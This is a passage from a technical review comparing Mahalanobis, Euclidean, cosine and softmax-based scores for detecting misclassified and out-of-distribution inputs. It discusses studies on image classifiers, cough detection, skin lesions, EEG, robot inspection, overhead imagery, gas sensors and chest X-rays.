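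With 250 calibration images, entropy still accepted 70.84%, but neither distance nor the combination could meet the target at any threshold. They failed because the guarantee covers 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once, which requires each bound to hold with 99.98% confidence. To certify a 5% error rate at that level, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error. At a similar coverage on the test set, about 2.2% of the images distance accepted were errors, which would be about four in 171.

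Adding distance to the other two signals lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. A weight of zero on distance would have kept the higher figure, so the drop reflects how the combination was fitted as well as what distance contributes. Gogulapati suggests that distance reordered the many images with confidence close to 1 because the regression maximizes the likelihood of the error labels rather than the quality of the ranking. The fit also relied on only 76 errors.

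All of these results come from one training run on one dataset. Gogulapati did not test out-of-distribution inputs, the gap between classes, or Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix.

### Comparisons of many scores

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues released FD-Shifts, a benchmark for measuring how well confidence scores detect wrong answers, whatever their cause. They argued that researchers were studying misclassification, OOD detection and selective prediction with incompatible tests, although all three serve the same purpose. Softmax confidence often beat more complex methods on FD-Shifts, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) recount in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

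Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the same framework to compare 22 scores on VGG-13 convolutional networks trained by three different methods and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. With four training datasets, this gave 16 comparisons on misclassified inputs. They ranked the scores by selective risk averaged over all coverages, and by the average share of all inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong. For each comparison, they then identified a top group of scores whose average ranks did not differ significantly.

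Scores based on class probabilities led on misclassified inputs for both kinds of network. The most frequent leaders were softmax confidence and GEN, a generalized form of entropy. On VGG-13, confidence scores learned during training also did well. A worked example on CIFAR-10 gives average ranks for six of the scores over 15 training runs:

| Score | What it measures | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
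| GEN | Spread of the class probabilities | 1.7 |
| Learned confidence | Output of an extra confidence branch | 2.2 |
| Softmax confidence | Largest class probability | 3.1 |
| CTM | Cosine similarity to the nearest weight vector | 3.9 |
| fDBD | Distance to the decision boundaries | 4.6 |
| Energy | Overall size of the output sums | 5.5 |

The energy score ranked last here for detecting misclassified inputs, but it was among the best scores for near-OOD inputs on the same type of network. A score's rank on OOD inputs is therefore a poor guide to its rank on misclassified inputs.

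Neither version of Mahalanobis distance was among the leaders on misclassified inputs. Mahalanobis++, which scales embeddings to unit length, did better than the plain version in 93% of the OOD tests on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the vision transformer, but it reached the top group in only two of 48 OOD comparisons. These OOD results are of little use for judging how the two versions compare on misclassified inputs. Absence from a top group is also weak evidence of a real difference, because the tests used to form the groups did not adjust for the number of pairs compared. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier made this adjustment, Mahalanobis++ was in the top group in eight OOD comparisons instead of two.

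One score computed from embeddings was in the top group in three of the comparisons on misclassified inputs. It measures how well an embedding lines up with the weight vector of the predicted class, so it uses the directions in which the output layer separates the classes, which an ordinary distance to a class mean does not.

### Modelling the errors as well

Heng and Soh explain what an ideal score for errors would measure. Let $p_c(z)$ be the density of embeddings that the network labels correctly and $p_w(z)$ the density of those that it labels wrongly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, no score can do better than the likelihood ratio

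$$s(z) = \frac{p_c(z)}{p_w(z)}$$

A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors of any rule that rejects the same share of correct answers. Multiplying the ratio by the overall odds of a correct answer gives the odds that a particular input's label is right, so the ratio also ranks inputs by the probability that their labels are right.

Mahalanobis distance estimates how common an embedding is, which resembles $p_c$ but doesn't account for $p_w$. It therefore gives the same score to the inputs at −2 and 2 on the line, although the odds of a correct label are about 9 million to 1 at −2 and 1 to 1 at 2.

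To include $p_w$, Heng and Soh split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. They estimate class means and a shared covariance for each group, then subtract the squared distance to the nearest "wrong" mean from the squared distance to the nearest "correct" one. A large difference marks a suspect input. A second version uses the difference between the logarithms of Euclidean nearest-neighbour distances. Both versions need labelled examples that the network misclassifies. A network that has almost memorized its training set makes few errors on it, so an engineer would have to collect them from other labelled data.

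They also tested the gap between the two largest output sums, or logits. Under the Gaussian model with equally common classes, this gap is exactly half the gap between the two smallest squared Mahalanobis distances, which makes it the output layer's equivalent of the distance gap described above. It ranks inputs in the same order as softmax confidence when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are more, because softmax confidence also depends on the remaining classes and on the overall scale of the logits.

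The table gives selective risk averaged over all coverages, in percent, so lower is better. EVA is an image classifier trained with labels, and CLIP labels an image by finding the best-matching caption. The sketch column is for a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and drawings of the same classes. The last column is for a small language model that classifies Amazon reviews.

| Score | EVA, ImageNet | EVA, with sketches | CLIP, ImageNet | Reviews |
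|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.32 | 8.15 | 9.08 | 12.2 |
| Logit gap | 2.33 | 5.90 | 4.83 | 12.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.01 | 7.26 | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.00 | 7.15 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| Mahalanobis, correct minus wrong | 2.56 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 12.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, correct minus wrong | 2.60 | 5.91 | 4.60 | 12.4 |
| Mahalanobis difference plus logit gap | 2.26 | 5.45 | 4.13 | 12.2 |

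On ordinary photographs and reviews, both plain distances did worse than softmax confidence. Including the errors cut the average risk of the Mahalanobis score by more than a third in both ImageNet columns and the reviews, and by about a fifth on sketches. But the logit gap did about as well without extra data. No score clearly beat softmax confidence on the reviews.

Plain distances beat softmax confidence on the sketches, which is an exception to the pattern. A drawing of a dog still has a correct label, but it looks unlike the training photographs, so the network is more likely to misclassify it. Distance measures how unusual an input is, so it detects errors better when unusual inputs cause many of them.

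Heng and Soh prove that softmax confidence is optimal if it equals the true probability of a correct label, and that the Mahalanobis difference is optimal if the embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified inputs are both Gaussian. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, so the evidence for the new scores has to come from experiments. Estimating the covariance takes a lot of data. With 1% of the labelled ImageNet images, about 13 per class, the average risk of the Mahalanobis combination on CLIP rose from 4.13% to 10.5%, while that of the nearest-neighbour combination rose only from 3.98% to 4.58%.

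### Cough detection, a contrary case

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, report the opposite result for a network that classifies audio recordings as cough or not cough. On 12,161 test recordings, the network made 3,168 cough detections, 1,899 of them real coughs and 1,269 false alarms. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold that kept 90% of the real coughs, it removed 65% of the false alarms and raised the share of detections that were real from 59.9% to 79.5%. This threshold rejected about a third of all detections. Solkhan and colleagues chose it using the labelled test data.

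Two probability-based methods proved inadequate. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. This uncertainty was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and keeping only the most certain half of the recordings cut accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant to make the probabilities more realistic. It improved F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by only 1.9 points.

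The evidence against ordinary confidence is weaker than it looks. With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve a network's ranking of recordings by cough probability, because it doesn't change their order. Rescaled confidence did help with rejection, raising accuracy by more than 11 points when the network answered only half of the recordings. A fair comparison with Mahalanobis distance requires the AUROC for confidence on the 3,168 detections, which Solkhan and colleagues don't report.

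Unlike the distance used elsewhere, the one in the cough study has a single mean and covariance, estimated from coughs that the network detected correctly, so a smaller distance means that a recording is more like a cough. Among recordings that the network labelled "not cough", the missed coughs had smaller distances than the true negatives, with an AUROC of 0.82. A rule that rejects large distances would therefore accept those errors. In both tests the distance separated coughs from other sounds, so it acted as a second cough detector that corrects the network's errors.

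The false alarms were not formally OOD inputs, because "not cough" is the correct label for any other sound. But in a sample of 186 false alarms reviewed by one listener, 61% involved speech, mostly people reading out letters or counting, and another 9% were silent. Solkhan and colleagues say that speech and household noise are largely missing from the collections used to train cough detectors. If that is true of this network, many of its false alarms were, like the sketches, unfamiliar inputs that still had a correct label. The missed coughs were different, since the largest category in the reviewed sample of them, at 30%, was ordinary, clear coughs.

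A threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 of 82% on the validation half of the recordings but 34% on the test half. Error in the estimated covariance can account for most of this drop, although Solkhan and colleagues conclude from it that such thresholds don't transfer even between two halves of one dataset. They chose the threshold on the same coughs they had used to estimate the mean and covariance. Those coughs had an average distance of 30.8, which implies an embedding of roughly 950 to 1,000 dimensions. If the validation half contained about 1,900 correctly detected coughs, like the test half, the formula for fresh examples predicts an average distance of 44 to 46 on new coughs. The measured average was 44.7. Setting the threshold on a third set of recordings would probably have avoided the problem.

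### Euclidean against Mahalanobis on errors

None of these studies compares how many errors Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances to the class means catch at the same rejection rate. *ShiftGuard* uses a distance intermediate between the two, and the cough study has no Euclidean score.

The closest available comparison is Heng and Soh's, which tests Mahalanobis distance against Euclidean distance to the nearest training examples. The Euclidean score had a slightly lower average risk in all four columns of their table, by 0.01 points for EVA on ImageNet and by 1.2 points on the reviews. But distance to the nearest training examples is not a reliable substitute for Euclidean distance to class means, as the earlier example of two clusters showed. The averages also don't show which score does better at any particular rejection rate.

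The overlap count proposed earlier would test this directly, and it needs only a moderate number of errors. Suppose each distance rejects 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and one catches 40 errors that the other misses, while the other catches 20 that the first misses. The difference of 20 is about 2.6 times its standard error ($\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$), so a single test set of this size could reveal a difference that matters for a particular network.

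## Applied studies in medicine, robotics, remote sensing and sensing

Applied studies show how the distances handle changes that a system meets in use, such as a new camera, glare on a dial or a weak sensor signal, which tests on standard photo collections do not show. Some of these studies have only a few dozen examples for estimating a covariance. Their evidence is also less reliable than that from the standard tests, because some test sets are small and some studies may have tuned their settings on the data they report. In addition, two of the main comparisons use cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, and the two measures give the same ranking only for vectors of length one.

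### When foreign inputs look safer than valid ones

In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) compared distances on networks that classify skin lesions. The training images came from ISIC 2018, a public collection with eight classes, and the foreign images came from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs. Each network computes an embedding of 16 numbers. Domain-adversarial training rewarded each network for making images from the two collections hard to tell apart, so that the camera would not influence the diagnosis. The 13 networks form three families, which differ in the strength of a penalty that keeps information about the lesion separate from information about its context.

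The Mahalanobis score uses class means and a tied covariance from the ISIC training images, while the cosine score uses only the class means. Tran set no threshold and measured the AUROC for separating foreign images from ISIC test images, with about 2,300 foreign and 5,070 ISIC images per network. The audit's count of eight scores includes three versions of the same nearest-neighbour score, and the table shows only one of them.

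| Score | No penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | All 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 40.1% | 40.8% | 39.3% | 40.2% |
| Cosine, same class means | 41.1% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| Euclidean, 10th-nearest neighbour | 41.3% | 41.7% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| Density estimate for each class | 41.6% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| Energy (from the output sums) | 42.9% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
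| ViM (embedding and output sums) | 38.1% | 39.2% | 38.6% | 38.7% |

Removing the covariance raised the AUROC by 1.6 points, but both scores were below chance. The foreign images were typically closer to a class mean than the ISIC images were. In the networks without the penalty, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for the foreign images and 13.5 for the ISIC images. A rule that rejects distant inputs would therefore tend to reject the ISIC images rather than the foreign ones.

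At full strength, the penalty raised the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 76 to about 5,330, so the two distances could differ more. The gap between the Mahalanobis and cosine scores widened from 1.0 to 4.6 points, but the last family has only three networks, and Tran found no significant trend in either score.

According to Tran, the embeddings still contain information about where an image came from, but not in a form these scores can use. Classifiers trained on the same embeddings to distinguish the two collections reached AUROCs of 72% to 81%. This can happen if the foreign images lie slightly to one side within the ISIC clouds, where their distance to the mean is small but a classifier trained on both groups can find the boundary. A rejection rule has no labelled foreign images to learn from, so a distance should not be expected to match those figures. Tran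 also tested whether shorter embeddings or a pull towards the most common class (moles) explained the reversal, and concluded that neither fully explains it.

The test is deliberately hard because the scores must detect the same foreign collection that training was meant to hide. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the distance scores averaged 82.8% on the same task. That result comes from a single network with a different architecture and 2,048-dimensional embeddings, so the difference can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. Tran also didn't test whether the networks misclassified the images that each score would reject. A smartphone photograph of a mole still has a correct label, which a network could predict even if the image came from a foreign collection.

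Euclidean distance to the class means would probably have failed too. Cosine similarity is not an exact substitute for Euclidean distance, but the nearest-neighbour score, which uses Euclidean distance on unscaled embeddings, did just as badly.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found a similar reversal in recordings of brain activity. They altered test recordings to mimic equipment changes or processing mistakes, then measured Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance. Across two hospital datasets, the AUROC was 79% to 93% when they changed the reference electrodes, but 15% to 35% when they filtered out slow waves. The more they filtered out, the safer the recordings looked, possibly because filtering weakens the signal and shortens the embeddings. Müller and Hein found that shorter embeddings can make OOD images look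 safe. Bomatter and Gouk didn't test Euclidean distance.

### Robots with few example runs

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) compared Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance on videos from a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained two networks to predict the next frame, one on 14 videos of successful readings and the other on 14 videos of known failures, such as a blocked view. A pretrained encoder supplies the embeddings. The Euclidean score is the distance to the mean of the calibration data, and the Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from a fitted Gaussian. Each video's score is the highest score among its frame pairs.

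The thresholds are quantiles of the scores from 45 successful and 37 failed calibration videos. The system classifies a run as OOD only if its scores exceed the thresholds for both networks. The test set had another 45 successes and 37 failures, plus 53 OOD videos with shadows, glare or blur.

| Threshold | Score | OOD detected | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | Mahalanobis | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
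| 90% quantile | Euclidean | 54.7% | 81.1% | 40.0% |
| 90% quantile | Prediction error | 90.6% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| 95% quantile | Mahalanobis | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 95% quantile | Euclidean | 37.7% | 73.0% | 17.8% |
| 95% quantile | Prediction error | 77.4% | 89.2% | 75.6% |

At the lower threshold, Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 OOD runs and Euclidean distance detected 29. Mahalanobis distance also reportedly rejected 10% of valid runs at that threshold and 5% at the higher one. The low Euclidean figures for successes measure a different error, because the system recognises a success only if the run passes the success network's check and fails the failure network's check. Raising both thresholds made both checks easier to pass, yet the share of successes recognised with Euclidean distance fell from 40% to 18%. The main problem was evidently that many successful runs also passed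 the failure network's check.

The Mahalanobis figures reported for valid runs equal the quantiles that set the thresholds, which suggests that they are intended rates instead of measured ones. They can't come from counts of test videos, because 40 of 45 successes would be 88.9% and 41 would be 91.1%, so no count gives 90.0%.

The true rate of false rejections could be much higher. Ho and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis score overfits the calibration set and can reject valid runs that merely look different. Each encoded frame has at least 576 numbers, while a few dozen short videos, each made of similar frames, provide little independent information about the covariance. As in the earlier estimates with too few examples, the calibration videos would then look close and almost any new video would look far away. Even perfect detection of OOD runs would be of little use if the system also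 rejected most new valid runs.

Two other observations support this interpretation. Shrinkage and dropping directions made the covariance more stable but removed the separation between valid and OOD runs. On successful runs, in videos about ten seconds long, the Mahalanobis score crossed the failure network's threshold about nine seconds before a human observer could judge the outcome. Ho and colleagues preferred a score based on the error in predicting the next frame's embedding, which requires no covariance matrix.

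*SAFE* (2025), a larger comparison on robot arms, tests whether the embeddings of a network that controls a robot reveal that the robot is failing at its task. This is closer to detecting misclassification than to OOD detection. Each score is the distance to the successful runs minus the distance to the failed runs, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) explains. The Mahalanobis version fits one Gaussian to each group, and the Euclidean version averages the distances to the nearest stored examples.

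On tasks from which example runs had been taken, the average AUROCs were almost equal, at 80.3% for Mahalanobis distance and 80.9% for Euclidean distance. The table gives the AUROCs on new tasks. OpenVLA and the π0 models are the control networks, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated test environments.

| Network and environment | Mahalanobis | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
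| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 58.85% | 55.23% | 69.45% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 83.79% | 84.12% | 84.64% |
| π0, LIBERO | 74.31% | 70.73% | 70.31% |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 52.84% | 68.41% | 71.32% |
| Average | 67.45% | 69.62% | 73.93% |

Euclidean distance leads on average only because of SimplerEnv. Without it, Mahalanobis distance would lead by 2.3 points. Each test used three random splits of the tasks, so neither average is strong evidence for a general ranking. SimplerEnv does show that a Gaussian fitted to familiar tasks can become almost useless on new ones while a neighbour-based score still works.

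### Overhead images with 16 references per class

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, used a language model that also accepts images to identify scenes photographed from above, such as harbours and car parks. They gave the model each image with a lettered list of scene types and used its internal state at the answer position as the embedding. To add a new set of classes without further training, they averaged the embeddings of 16 reference images per class and assigned each new image to the best-matching average. They compared cosine similarity with Mahalanobis distance, for which they estimated a shared covariance from the reference images.

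For the 21 classes of UCM, a collection of land-use images, there are only 336 references. The estimated matrix is therefore ill-conditioned, and Chen and colleagues add a multiple of the average variance to every eigenvalue:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = \Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

This gives the same ranking as the earlier shrinkage formula with $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Their default of $\lambda = 0.02$ is very mild shrinkage, while $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/3$. On UCM, accuracy stayed between 88.1% and 89.9% across all the values of $\lambda$ they tried, so the method didn't depend on a precise setting.

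AID, with 30 classes, and NWPU, with 45, are larger collections of the same kind. These are the accuracies without rejection:

| Model fine-tuned on | Tested on | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID | UCM | 78.76% | 89.43% |
| AID | NWPU | 64.55% | 78.52% |
| UCM | NWPU | 64.50% | 77.99% |
| UCM | UCM | 82.86% | 89.05% |
| UCM | AID | 96.46% | 96.90% |
| AID | AID | 97.51% | 97.40% |

Mahalanobis distance led by 6 to 14 points on UCM and NWPU, but the lead almost disappeared on AID, where cosine similarity was already above 96%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the embeddings, which they believe vary about equally in all directions on AID, because changing $\lambda$ hardly affected accuracy there. However, one would also expect $\lambda$ to have little effect when few errors remain to correct.

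For OOD detection, they treated 14 UCM classes as known and 7 as unknown, and split AID into 20 and 10.

| Dataset | Model fine-tuned on | Cosine AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine FPR@95 | Mahalanobis FPR@95 | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | AID | 88.3% | 91.5% | 60.3% | 46.7% | 0.05 |
| UCM | Known UCM classes | 91.2% | 94.3% | 38.1% | 29.0% | 0.1 |
| AID | UCM | 99.4% | 98.7% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 0.1 |
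| AID | Known AID classes | 99.1% | 99.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.5 |

In the third row, the covariance correction nearly tripled the share of unknown images accepted, although Chen and colleagues call it harmless where it isn't needed. The value of $\lambda$ also varies between the tests, even though they say they did no tuning for individual datasets. The gains on UCM are probably too large for this to matter, but the small gain in the last row could come from the choice of $\lambda$.

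Both distances distinguished unknown scenes from known ones much better than the model's confidence in its lettered answer did. In the first test, that confidence had an AUROC of 38.5%, so it was usually higher for unknown scenes than for known ones.

The study also reports selective accuracy, which few of these comparisons do. With the AID-trained model on NWPU, rejecting half of the images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.9% with Mahalanobis distance and from 64.6% to 74.7% with cosine similarity. The Mahalanobis lead shrank from 14.0 to 12.2 points, so the lead came from more accurate labels, not from rejection. These accuracies imply that rejection removed 69% of the Mahalanobis system's errors and 64% of the cosine system's. This suggests that Mahalanobis distance ranks images by reliability slightly better, but the two systems make different errors, and only a test with the same labels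 for both could isolate the effect of rejection.

### Gas sensors and a separate covariance for each class

Chen, Song and colleagues' *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses Euclidean distance as the simpler score. The data are readings of ten gases from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. Each of 50 experiments treated six randomly chosen gases as known and the other four as unknown, with 180 training samples per known gas. Each input is labeled with its nearest class, and its distance to that class is the rejection score.

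In gas-sensing experiments with a convolutional network, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 95.0% to 97.9%. With the rejection of known gases fixed at 5%, the share of unknown samples detected rose from 82.5% to 90.5%. The system itself instead sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on validation data. The AUROC gap is about four times its standard error if the 50 experiments are treated as independent, though they reuse the same ten gases. The Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each gas, with 0.0001 added to every eigenvalue, so the result doesn't directly test the tied version.

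Accuracy on the known gases stayed close to 100% with both distances, so this gain, unlike the lead on overhead images, comes from rejection rather than better labels.

Rescaling the embeddings and giving them length one raised the AUROC to 98.5%. Chen, Song and colleagues didn't test Euclidean distance on the rescaled embeddings, and the covariance may contribute less once the lengths are equal. They trained and tested a new network at each of five distances from the gas source. The detection rates therefore don't show whether a system calibrated close to the source would work farther away, although they present the method as robust to signals that weaken with distance.

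### The best layer depends on the abnormality

All these comparisons measure distance at one point in a network. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured it after every operation in networks trained to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one test, the training scans showed no medical devices and the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the training scans came only from men and the OOD scans from women.

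| Network | OOD scans | AUROC, last hidden layer | AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% (operation 51) |
| ResNet-18 | Women | 55.6% | 72.2% (operation 44) |
| VGG-16 | Pacemakers | 55.8% | 76.4% (operation 40) |
| VGG-16 | Women | 55.2% | 76.3% (operation 43) |

Detection was close to chance in every case at the last hidden layer, where most systems measure distance. Measuring distance at the best layer instead raised the AUROC by 17 to 21 points, far more than including the covariance did in the gas or overhead-image tests. Tests with artificial marks on the scans showed the same pattern, and grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths.

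An engineer can't pick the best layer without examples of the abnormality. On the ResNet-18, a sum of the distances at different layers, excluding the last hidden one, reached 71.4% for pacemakers and 70.3% for women. Including the last hidden layer lowered these figures to 64.5% and 64.3%.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also tried four separate detectors at different depths, rejecting a scan if any of them flagged it. This reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on valid and OOD scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. But they chose the four thresholds using the OOD scans, so they describe the result as an upper bound.

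The study's formula uses a separate covariance for each class, and the study didn't test Euclidean distance. Earlier layers may also have a different variance profile from the last one, so which distance works better may depend on the layer.
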